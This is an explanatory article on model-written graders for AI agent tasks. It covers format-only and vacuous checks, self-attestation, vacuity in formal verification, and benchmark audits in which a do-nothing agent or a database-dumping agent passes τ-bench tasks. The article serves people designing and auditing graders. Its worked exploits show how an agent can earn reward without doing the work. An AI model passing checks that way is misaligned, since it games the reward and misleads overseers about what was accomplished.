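# Graders written by language models that check only the form of an answer

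## Automated graders and why language models write them

An automated grader is a program that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. The agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query a database or click through a website, and it may take dozens of steps before it stops. Developers run agents on thousands of tasks, many times each, which produces more results than people can inspect. Each task therefore comes with a short piece of code that examines the result and returns a verdict. Language models now write much of this code, and some of it checks very little.

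### What an agent task consists of

Suppose an agent is given a folder with a year of orders from 50 customers and asked to write a JSON file (JSON is a plain-text format for lists and records) naming the three customers who spent the most. The *instruction* is that request. The *environment* is the folder, the order data and the tools the agent may use. The *submission* is what the grader examines, which is a file in this example but could be a typed answer, a patch to a program, a series of tool calls or the final state of a database in other tasks. The *grader* is the code that takes the submission and returns pass, fail or a score. Papers also call it a verifier, a validator, a judge function or a test suite. In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) call the task, environment and verifier together a gym.

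*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting on a world it sees only in part. The model includes a reward function $R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$, which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. In a textbook problem, $R$ cannot be wrong, because it defines the goal. In an agent task, the instruction gives the goal in ordinary English, and the grader is an attempt to turn that English into $R$, so $R$ can fail to match the goal.

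A grader can fail by checking the wrong thing. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also compares graders written in code with language-model judges and human reviewers. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Model judges handle free text better, but their verdicts vary between runs, and developers have to calibrate them against human verdicts. The guide recommends deterministic graders wherever the task allows them.

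Developers use the grader's verdicts for benchmarking and for training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and a system's score is the share of tasks with a passing verdict. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and the verdict on each attempt serves as a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The same task and grader can be used for both purposes. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that training is the main use. One start-up employee estimated that demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking.

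A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in a benchmark. If a benchmark's grader is wrong, someone can fix it and score the old submissions again. By the time someone fixes a grader used in training, its verdicts have already changed the model, and it may have rewarded the same error many times.

### Why models write the graders

Language models write graders mainly because training requires so many. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model trained on 24,667 coding tasks, with prompts extracted from real issues and proposed fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. For more general work, an agent synthesised 1,827 environments with tools, tasks, solution functions and verification functions. Each task needs its own code to check for success, because code that recognises the three biggest customers can't check a flight booking.

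Hand-made tasks are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, including the grader. Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. If every attempt at a task passes, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from it, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, with the difficulty adjusted as the model changes. The computer-use system in *SCALECUA* (2026) generates these tasks automatically. When the model in training fails a task, the generator finds the step where it went wrong, splits the task into easier ones, and gives each a new starting state and a new verifier. For tasks the model already solves, the generator chains several goals and their verifiers into a harder task. More than 100 workers do this in parallel, and human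 authors probably could not keep pace.

A developer could avoid all this code by having one general-purpose language model judge every attempt. But Noronha and colleagues report that such judges show position bias, favor longer answers, and score inconsistently. A short program that compares the submission with a known value avoids these faults if it makes the right comparison. Ensuring that it does is now the difficult part. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent model, describes the central challenge for its coding tasks as producing them at scale while keeping the reward faithful to correctness. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling is the "number one bottleneck".

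### One pipeline from website to reward

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a pipeline for training agents to use websites, in which models write nearly everything. Real sites are poorly suited to training because an agent can disturb other users, the site may block it, and outsiders can't check the site's database to see whether an action worked.

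In the pipeline, a coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real website and builds a working copy, with pages, server code and a database full of plausible data. It also writes a Python toolkit that can query the database directly, and scripts that start and reset the site. The agent then browses its copy, files bug reports and fixes the bugs it finds.

Next, a language model is prompted to write 50 realistic tasks for the copied site. For each task it must supply an instruction, a short program that works out the answer through the toolkit, the program's result, and a judge. On a copy of an apartment-listing site, one instruction is to find the name and minimum monthly price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program searches the listings for Columbus, sorts them by price and takes the first. The judge then checks that the agent's answer includes the name and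 price the program returned. The agent in training has no access to the toolkit, so it has to find the listing by clicking through the pages. At the end, the judge returns a binary reward.

Chae and colleagues sampled attempts, used that reward to keep the ones that passed, and fine-tuned small models on them. They left reinforcement learning to future work. The pipeline produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites. Each site cost $3.60 and took 83.5 minutes on average, for a total cost of roughly $540. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, commissioning the same number of tasks would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million. The quality may well differ, but the difference in cost is large enough to explain why developers accept some risk.

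Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 items, two students to each half, and rated 76% of the judges correct. The most common fault was in the reset scripts, which refilled the database with different random data, so that the recorded answer no longer matched the site. Rerunning the answer program catches this fault but would miss others. For example, one sample task asks how many results appear after filtering a pet-adoption site to cats, and the judge requires the answer to include "2". If that is a plain text search, 12 and 20 pass as well. Even so, training on the filtered attempts raised one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks on sites the model had not trained on. Training can apparently benefit from imperfect graders, at least when most of them compare the answer with a real value.

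### Four submissions to the customer task

Suppose a developer asks a language model to write the grader for the customer task. It might plausibly produce this:

```python
import json

def grade(path="top_customers.json"):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            data = json.load(f)
    except (FileNotFoundError, json.JSONDecodeError):
        return False
    return isinstance(data, list)
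```

The code opens the file and checks that it parses as JSON and holds a list. It never uses the order data. It would grade four possible submissions as follows.

| Submission | Contents of the file | This grader | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no file | fail | fail |
| Empty list | `[]` | pass | fail |
| Three wrong names | `["Ames", "Boyd", "Cole"]` | pass | fail |
| Three right names | `["Diaz", "Egan", "Ford"]` | pass | pass |

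There are 19,600 ways to choose three customers out of 50. Barring ties, one of them is right, and the grader passes them all.

The first row is a *null submission*, which is an empty answer or an environment left exactly as the agent found it. This grader rejects it only because the folder came without a placeholder file. If the folder had included one containing an empty list, an agent that did nothing would have passed. The empty list and the three wrong names are *well-formed wrong submissions*, which have the format and types the grader requires but the wrong content. The last row is the *reference solution*, or gold solution, which the developer knows or assumes to be correct and uses to test the grader. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grader can pass a correct answer. It cannot expose the fault here, because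 a grader that accepts every list also accepts the correct one.

Two rates describe a grader's accuracy. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct submissions it accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect submissions it rejects. On the four submissions above, the grader has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of one in three. Neither rate is enough alone, because a grader that always outputs "pass" has a perfect true positive rate. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so a grader that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

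The true negative rate also depends heavily on which wrong submissions the tester tries. If the only wrong submissions are missing files, the customer grader's rate is 100%. If the tester adds 100 lists of wrong names to the original four submissions, the rate drops to about 1%.

*Mutation testing* deliberately produces informative failures. The tester introduces small faults into a piece of code and counts how many the tests detect. In the customer task, the tester could take a correct program and reverse the sort order, so that it names the three lowest spenders. The grader would still pass it. Yin and colleagues, who trace the technique to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, also apply it to graders. They alter or remove one check in a grader and see whether the verdict changes for any submission in their collection. If no verdict changes, the collection does not test that check.

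What the customer grader would do in training follows from simple arithmetic. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. As Li and colleagues set it out, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (a small constant, which keeps the denominator above zero, is left out here). A positive weight makes the behaviour more likely. Let the four submissions form one group. A correct grader gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the right names get a weight of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The grader above gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. Now the missing file gets −1.73, and the empty list, the wrong names and the right names all get +0.58. The model learns to write a list. Once it does so every time, all the rewards are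 equal, every weight is zero, and the task has nothing more to teach.

The customer grader accepts too much, but models also write graders that reject correct work. For one retail task in Yin and colleagues' collection, a model-written grader used a list of keywords to recognise three office items. The list left out headphones, so the grader counted only two items and rejected all nine correct submissions. Anthropic reports that in CORE-Bench, an existing benchmark, the expected answer to one question was 96.124991… and the grading penalised an answer of 96.12. After researchers fixed this and other problems and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a less restrictive set-up, its score rose from 42% to 95%.

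Developers are much more likely to notice the second fault, rejecting correct answers. It looks odd when a capable model fails every attempt at a task, and Anthropic advises treating a zero pass rate over many trials as a probable sign of a broken task. A grader that accepts too much produces the passes developers hoped for, so they have little reason to open the file and read the names.

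## How a check can accept any well-formed output

The customer grader's fault is in which submissions it accepts. For a given task, let $S$ be all possible submissions, $C$ the correct ones, $W$ the well-formed ones and $A$ the ones the grader accepts. A perfect grader has $A = C$. The customer instruction states the format, so every correct submission is well-formed and $C \subseteq W$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, the environment as the agent finds it.

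### Three ways to accept too much

| Defect | In symbols | In the customer task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $A = S$ | the function always returns `True` |
| Accepts anything well-formed | $W \subseteq A$ | any JSON list passes |
| Accepts no work | $s_0 \in A$ but $s_0 \notin C$ | the folder comes with a placeholder file, and the placeholder passes |

The condition $s_0 \notin C$ matters because doing nothing is sometimes correct. If a customer wants a refund that the shop's policy forbids, an agent that leaves the payment records unchanged should pass.

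A check is *vacuous* if passing it gives little or no evidence that the agent did the task. A *format-only check* is a vacuous check that tests an output's existence, syntax, schema, type or length but not its content, so it accepts any well-formed output.

A null submission, which contains no work, exposes a grader that accepts everything and one that accepts submissions with no work. But it can miss a format-only grader, which rejects malformed null submissions, as the customer grader does when a file is missing.

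To expose a format-only grader reliably, the tester needs a well-formed wrong submission. Take the pure case, $A = W$. The grader correctly fails everything malformed and correctly passes everything in $C$. Its verdict is wrong only on $W \setminus C$, the submissions that are well-formed and wrong. A tester who leaves those out can run thousands of trials without seeing an error. (One accepted wrong answer proves only that the grader makes mistakes. Showing that it accepts all of $W$ means reading the code.)

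Testing a grader on well-formed wrong answers doesn't replace testing it on an empty answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes tests of a language model that graded constructed answers to science and mathematics questions. The answers included wrong options, different answers, integers off by one and empty answers. The grader made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer.

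### Checks that stop at the container

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 patterns that make a test weak. In this benchmark, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes or collects the tests, which number 248,853 across 200 tasks. A linter, a program that reads code without running it, searches the tests for the 21 patterns, and the agent revises whatever it flags. This feedback cut the share of tests in a suite that a dummy program, one with no real functionality, could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. At the end, Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes.

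They rate 14 of the patterns high, meaning that a trivially incorrect program is likely to pass. Six are medium and one is low. Several of them concern checks on the container rather than what is in it. For the customer task, such checks might look like this:

```python
path = "top_customers.json"
assert os.path.exists(path)                   # any file
assert os.path.getsize(path) > 0              # any file with a byte in it
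data = json.load(open(path))
assert isinstance(data, list)                 # any list
assert all(isinstance(x, str) for x in data)  # any list of strings
assert len(data) == 3                         # any three strings
```

In Python, `assert` stops the test with an error if the condition after it is false. Three invented names pass all six lines of checks and loading, even though those lines look thorough.

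For command-line programs, the equivalent is a test of the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops. Zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong. This is one of the generated tests that Yang and colleagues print:

```python
def test_help_flag(run_binary):
    result = run_binary(["--help"])
    assert result.returncode == 0
```

A program that prints nothing and exits normally when run with `--help` passes the test. The test doesn't check the help text, even though printing it is the option's only purpose.

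Another printed example requires only that the output contain an asterisk. The linter uses a rough rule that flags any search for a string shorter than 15 characters. Yang and colleagues include among their good tests one for the database program DuckDB, which loads two people from a file, queries for values over 150, and requires "Bob" to appear in the output and "Alice" not to. The rule as stated would flag the search for "Bob", which has three characters, but the test is a real one, because a program that prints nothing or prints the whole file fails it. Someone therefore still has to decide whether the code the linter flags checks anything of substance.

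Length checks also appear in formal verification. Some programming languages let a programmer write a specification of what a function must do and then prove that the code meets it. The specification serves as the grader. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. It requires only that the result have the right length, so a function that returns the right number of zeros meets it.

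### Conditions that cannot fail and assertions that never run

Other checks mention the right content and are still empty. The bluntest example is a condition with an escape:

```python
assert set(data) == expected or True
```

The whole expression is true whatever the names are. Yang and colleagues' linter also flags milder versions, such as a test that accepts output beginning with either `gcc -c` or `clang -c`. That test still rejects nearly everything, so it isn't vacuous, but the agent could have run the original program to find out which command was right.

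An exception handler can have the same effect as `or True`. This is the core of another generated test from ProgramBench:

```python
try:
    data = json.loads(result.stdout)
    assert len(data) > 0
except Exception:
    pass
```

The last two lines are presumably there to keep the test running when the output isn't valid JSON, but they also catch the exception that Python raises when an `assert` fails. The test therefore passes whatever the program prints, including invalid JSON and the empty list that the assertion was meant to reject.

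Code can also skip a perfectly good assertion:

```python
if os.path.exists(path):
    data = json.load(open(path))
    assert set(data) == expected
```

The test has no `else`, so when the file is missing, it ends without an error and counts as a pass. This grader rejects three wrong names but accepts an agent that did nothing, which is the opposite of how the original customer grader behaves. A tester who tried only wrong names would approve it.

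Loops have the same weakness:

```python
for name in data:
    assert name in expected
```

If `data` is an empty list, the body of the loop never runs. Python's `all()` also returns true for an empty collection, by the logical convention that a statement about every member of an empty set is true. `any()` returns false, so `assert not any(...)` passes too. Requiring `len(data) == 3` before the loop is a format check, but it fixes the problem for the empty list.

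Programmers made these mistakes long before language models did. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, searched 67 popular open-source Java projects for *rotten green tests*, which are tests that pass although at least one of their assertions never executes. They found 427 of these tests in 26 of the projects. One test in Alibaba's Sentinel library looped over a list that was always empty. Another, in Apache Flink, kept its assertions inside an `if` whose condition was always false, and a third, also in Flink, returned before reaching its assertions. So a model that learned to write tests from public code had plenty of bad examples, although Martinez and colleagues don't investigate that.

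They treat one pattern more leniently than ProgramBench does. If both branches of an `if` contain assertions, only one branch can run, and this may be legitimate. Their example is a test with one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions. ProgramBench rates the same pattern as high severity because it suggests that results differ from run to run. This is reasonable for ProgramBench, since every test runs in the same container and the correct branch shouldn't vary.

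Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it should examine is absent. An agent can pass such a check by deleting what it was supposed to produce. One example was their grader for invented legal citations, which searched the agent's text for citations and compared each with a reference set. They had built the search pattern from that same reference set, so the grader never found or checked a made-up case in an unknown law reporter. In 57 agent loops from their own catalogue, they found 47 vacuous checks in code that had already passed review and shipped.

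Scoring formulas can turn missing tests into full marks:

```python
score = 1 - failed / max(total, 1)
```

The `max` prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent's patch breaks the program so badly that the test runner can't load any tests. Then `failed` and `total` are both zero, and the score is 1. Under Bhardwaj and colleagues' rule, the grader should fail the work in this situation, because having nothing to check is a fact about the work rather than a technical fault.

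### Expected values from the wrong source

A grader may compare content strictly and still accept anything, if the expected value comes from the submission:

```python
data = json.load(open("top_customers.json"))
json.dump(data, open("expected.json", "w"))
...
assert data == json.load(open("expected.json"))
```

Developers call a stored expected output a *golden file*. Here the test writes the agent's answer into the golden file and then confirms that the two match. The mistake is easy to see in four lines but harder to see in a long test, where the write may sit in a setup function far from the comparison. Yang and colleagues have a rule for this mistake, and two more for tests whose description mentions a golden file that the code never uses or never compares for equality.

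Trusting an agent's account of its own work is a version of the same error:

```python
return "request has been added" in final_message
```

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a case that a check of form alone would get wrong. A traveller wants a quiet room away from the elevators. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty. ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks, therefore checks the records to confirm that the preference appears on the booking and that the support ticket is marked solved with the correct resolution.

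Checking the agent's actions more closely would be a poor substitute for checking whether it did the job. Microsoft shows a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order, and the test would reject an agent that did the job but read the ticket first. Some requirements do apply to what the agent writes. For example, the agent has to tell the customer that the room isn't guaranteed, and ThinkingBox checks this by asking a language model a narrow yes-or-no question.

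Bhardwaj and colleagues call this defect *self-attestation* and distinguish it from vacuity because the remedies differ. Adding a check that the file exists doesn't help when the agent chose the value in it. The grader must use a value that the agent can't control. They found three instances in their own software, including a test of a platform's installation policy that consulted a stand-in instead of the platform.

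### Four graders for the customer task

Suppose a developer writes four graders for the customer task, each stricter than the last. The weakest checks that the file exists. The next is the original grader, which requires a JSON list. The other two look like this, assuming that earlier code has loaded `names` and failed anything that isn't a list of strings:

```python
def schema_check(names, customers):
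    return len(names) == 3 and len(set(names)) == 3 and set(names) <= customers

def content_check(names, orders):
    totals = Counter()
    for order in orders:
        totals[order["customer"]] += order["amount"]
    top = {name for name, _ in totals.most_common(3)}
    return len(names) == 3 and set(names) == top
```

The schema check requires three different names from the list of 50 customers. The content check adds up the orders and compares the names, ignoring their sequence.

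| Grader | No file | The text `done` | `[]` | Three wrong customers | Three right customers | Chance that a random guess passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File exists | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| JSON list | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Schema check | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 |
| Content check | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 in 19,600 |

All four graders give the same verdict on the null submission, and the same is true of the reference solution, so a developer who tested them with only those two would have no reason to prefer the last one. The schema check looks much better than the graders before it because it rejects every wrong submission except one, but that one contains an error a competent agent is likely to make. An agent that counts orders instead of adding up the amounts may list the wrong three customers, but they will be real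 customers in correctly formatted JSON.

The last column is for an agent that picks three different customers at random. The content check passes one of the 19,600 possible sets. A random guess's chance of passing depends as much on the task as on the grader. If the question were whether Diaz spent more than Egan, an exact content check would pass half of all random guesses.

### How much a pass is worth

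Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass. Let $p$ be the probability that a submission is correct before anyone sees the verdict, $t$ the true positive rate and $n$ the true negative rate. After a pass, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)(1-n)}$$

Suppose an agent completes a task 30% of the time, and a grader checks only the format of its submissions. The grader accepts every correct submission, so $t = 1$. If 5% of the wrong submissions are malformed, it rejects only those, so $n = 0.05$. A pass then raises the probability that a submission is correct from 30% to $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.95)$, or about 31%.

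| Wrong submissions rejected | $t + n - 1$ | Probability of correctness after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30.0% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 31.1% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 46.2% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 81.1% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 97.7% |

The middle column is the measure that Yin and colleagues use, written as a fraction. At zero, the grader is as likely to pass an incorrect submission as a correct one, so its verdict carries no information. The last column depends on the 30% starting point. The same format-only grader looks excellent on a task that the agent nearly always completes, because almost every submission the grader passes is correct anyway.

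For a format-only grader, $n$ is the share of wrong submissions that are malformed, so it falls as agents get better at formatting. If only one wrong submission in 200 is malformed, a pass raises the probability that a submission is correct from 30% to 30.1%. The same check can therefore catch real failures in a weak model but be useless with a stronger one.

The content check has a true negative rate of 100%, since it accepts no wrong set of names. The 1 in 19,600 figure instead measures how well a pass separates an agent that did the calculation from one that guessed. If 30% of agents do the calculation correctly and the rest guess at random, an agent that passes the content check is about 99.99% likely to have done the calculation, whereas passing the schema check leaves that probability at 30%.

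More tests don't necessarily help. A submission has to pass every test in a suite, so the suite accepts only the intersection $A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_k$ of the sets its tests accept. If each set contains all of $W$, so does the intersection. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, but if all 770 checked only format, the suite would still accept any well-formed output. Adding one test that checks content would be enough to change what the suite accepts.

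### Vacuous passes in formal verification

Hardware engineers worked out much of this theory in the 1990s. In *model checking*, a program takes a description of a circuit and a property it should have, and determines whether the property holds in every possible run. A typical property is that the circuit eventually serves every request:

$$G(\text{request} \Rightarrow F\,\text{serviced})$$

$G$ means "at all times" and $F$ means "at some later time". If a design mistake prevents any request from ever occurring, the property is true and the model checker reports success. Beatty and Bryant called this *antecedent failure*, because the property's "if" part is never true.

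Beer and colleagues named the general problem vacuity in 1997. A property passes vacuously if it holds and would still hold whatever replaced some part of it. If that part occurs only once, trying "true" and "false" as replacements is enough. Replacing "serviced" with "false" gives $G(\text{request} \Rightarrow F\,\text{false})$, which fails if any request occurs. If the altered property still passes, there were no requests, and the original property passed vacuously.

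In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and could be made stronger without failing. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the method to more expressive ones.

The same test works on a grader. The customer grader's verdict should depend on the order data, so a tester can swap in another year's orders and grade the same answer again. If the biggest spenders are different that year, the answer is now wrong, but the original grader still passes it because the orders never affected its verdict.

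*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies the idea to machine-checked mathematics. Its checker replaces the statement a proof is meant to establish with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the theorem's assumptions most likely contradict one another, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. A result about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted the check. Its translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful, but its assumptions about the zeros were contradictory.

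Language models introduce new ways for a property to pass vacuously. According to *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026), a model that writes hardware properties may invent a signal that the circuit doesn't have and put it in the "if" part. The signal may then never become active, and the property passes within a few cycles. *LASA* (2025) prompts the model with nine rules about vacuity and has it judge whether its properties break them. This may help, but the check still relies on the model that wrote the properties.

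Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured the most extreme case, in which there is no property to check. They used Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its *postconditions*, which are statements about the program's result. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition. The verifier had proved other things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but nothing general about their answers. The worked example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions.

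A postcondition may also be present but check almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of `result >= 0` for a function that should return the largest number in a list. Code that always returns 0 satisfies it. Their remedy is a quick structural check that requires at least one postcondition, and at least one that refers to a separately written specification. The first requirement guards against the empty-loop problem, because a rule that *every* postcondition must refer to the specification would pass a program with no postconditions.

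A program fails this structural check if its postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification, even if the postcondition is complete and useful, such as `result == 2 * x`. A specification that is always true will pass. So the 94.7% counts missing postconditions of the kind the check looks for, and not every program that fails is worthless. Similarly, in model checking, Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that many vacuity warnings are highly informative but that users find some of them meaningless.

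A check can also be non-vacuous and still too weak to catch much. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) test for this with mutation testing in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*. They insert 20 faults per round into a circuit design and count how many the model-written properties detect. If the share is below 85%, the model gets the undetected faults back and strengthens the properties. In each design's best round, the properties detected 90% to 100% of the valid faults for six of the seven designs, but only 36.8% for the seventh, a memory controller. The researchers attribute the low score to timing faults that had no visible effect within the period the proof covered, so it didn't prove that the properties were bad.

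### Format checks as one condition among several

Format checks have a legitimate use. If another program will read `top_customers.json`, a file that doesn't parse is useless even if the right names are somewhere in it. If every correct submission is well-formed, testing for $W$ first never rejects a correct one, so a fail is conclusive. But a pass is almost no evidence that the submission is correct, so a format check needs a content check beside it.

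Careful designs check format alongside other properties. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), which describes a system that learns small verifiers from data, lists format and structure as one category of check, along with internal consistency, semantic correctness, and numerical or symbolic checks. The verifiers in *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates office tasks, test structure and also cross-check meaning against expected values from the source data. Before use, each verifier must grade a reference completion and some deliberate failures.

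Whether a well-formed wrong answer gets credit depends on how the grader combines the results of its checks. If a submission must pass both the format check and the content check, three wrong names in a valid list score zero. Cowork-Gym adds up weighted scores, with a cap for breaking certain rules. Under a plain weighted sum that gave structure 30% of the marks, an agent could score 0.3 every time for a well-formed wrong answer. That may usefully encourage a model that can't yet produce valid files, but it still rewards format alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a second check that must also pass can never increase the number of wrong submissions a grader accepts, though it may increase the number of correct ones it rejects.

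In a few tasks, the format is the only requirement. If the instruction is to choose a username of eight to twelve letters, then $C = W$ and a format check is a complete grader. Such tasks are rarer than they seem. For example, a format check is not enough for "Make this configuration file valid JSON", because an agent could pass the check by replacing the file with `{}`, which is valid JSON but discards the settings.

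It helps to write down what a pass from each grader does not show. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs with machine-checked proofs, does this for its graders in a table. A pass from the proof verifier shows that the code meets the specification the agent submitted, but not "that the specification says anything useful", which separate graders cover.

People who raise this objection often worry that strict checks reject good work, as happened in the headphones and CORE-Bench cases. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system in which models write verifiers, has a sensible rule that each assertion should use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones. For the customer task, that means ignoring the order of the names but not the names themselves. Before writing each assertion, the model must also consider whether a correct answer in a different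 but equivalent form would pass, and relax or remove the assertion if not. This step only guards against assertions that are too strict. An assertion that accepts every output would pass it, so the model must also make sure that each assertion still rejects wrong solutions.

In the last step of the instructions, the model checks the verifier it has just written. The file must be at the right path, load without errors, and have a main function with the right name and signature. A verifier that returns `True` for every submission meets all these conditions.

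## Audits of published agent benchmarks

Some benchmarks that AI companies quote when they release a model have graders with these faults. Researchers have found them by reading the code and by submitting work that should fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used both methods in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of conditions that a sound benchmark should meet, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks.

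### Task validity and outcome validity

The checklist rests on a chain of two equivalences:

$$\text{the agent has the capability} \iff \text{the task succeeds} \iff \text{the grader passes it}$$

Zhu and colleagues call the left-hand equivalence *task validity*. It fails if an agent without the capability can pass by taking a shortcut, or if nobody could complete the task. The right-hand equivalence is *outcome validity*, which fails if the grader's verdict differs from what happened. The weak graders for the customer task all lack outcome validity because they pass files with the wrong names.

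Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten benchmarks had a fault in task validity, seven had one in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. One of the reporting criteria was that developers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met this criterion, because its developers reported how a search engine did.

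Many of the faults do not involve empty checks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, checks each program's actual output on random numbers but never varies the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of programs graded correct by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, scores were too low because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

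Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could pass by doing nothing in two of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench and WebArena.

### The do-nothing agent in τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy while using tools that read and change a database. According to *τ-Bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. Some tasks also require particular text in the agent's replies.

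In some of the tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the fare conditions and refuses. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned immediately without looking anything up or replying. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, or 19 of 50 and about seven of 115, based on the task counts that systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* gives for the original release.

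Even a more careful comparison of the databases couldn't distinguish a justified refusal from a failure to act. Let $D_0$ be the database at the start, $D_T$ the database when the agent stops, and $D^*$ the goal state. The grader passes the agent if $D_T = D^*$. When the right response is to refuse, nothing in the database should change, so $D^* = D_0$. An agent that refuses for a good reason leaves $D_T = D_0$, and so does an agent that never starts. Any grader that checks only $D_T$ must therefore give both the same verdict. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what the agent told the customer or which records it read.

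The check does fail an agent that gives in and pays the refund, a mistake a real agent might well make with a persistent customer. A pass on one of these tasks is therefore decent evidence that the agent didn't break the rule against refunds, but no evidence that it read the rule or answered the customer.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed the whole database. The grader only searched the reply for the required text, so this worked on tasks where that text was something like "4". The agent passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Nearly all of its airline score came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, since only one other airline task had required text that this agent could supply.

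The checklist is not entirely consistent in how it classifies τ-bench's do-nothing fault. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing anything about airline tickets. In their detailed assessment, they count it against outcome validity, because some tasks have an empty ground truth. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The second classification seems more useful because it points to the repair. The refund task is sound, and the developers can keep it if the grader also examines the reply.

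τ-bench also earned full marks for supplying a reference solution to each task. As with the customer grader, the reference solution couldn't expose the fault, because it leaves the database unchanged and passes.

### Comparison with real agents

In their paper, Zhu and colleagues compare the do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Their other accounts name different models for the comparison. In the slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu attributes the 35% to o3-mini-high. The transcript of Kang's talk in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* names o4-mini-high, but the summary above it names o3-mini. The do-nothing agent's score is the same in the paper and the slides, and it doesn't depend on the model used for comparison.

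The three-point gap amounts to only one and a half of the 50 tasks. The bigger problem is that a score of 35% reveals little about how an agent would handle an airline's bookings. Nineteen tasks require no action and no particular reply, and the other 31 require an action or a particular reply. An agent could score 35% by passing only tasks from the 19 and completing none of the 31. Another could get the same score by granting every forbidden request and completing about 56% of the 31.

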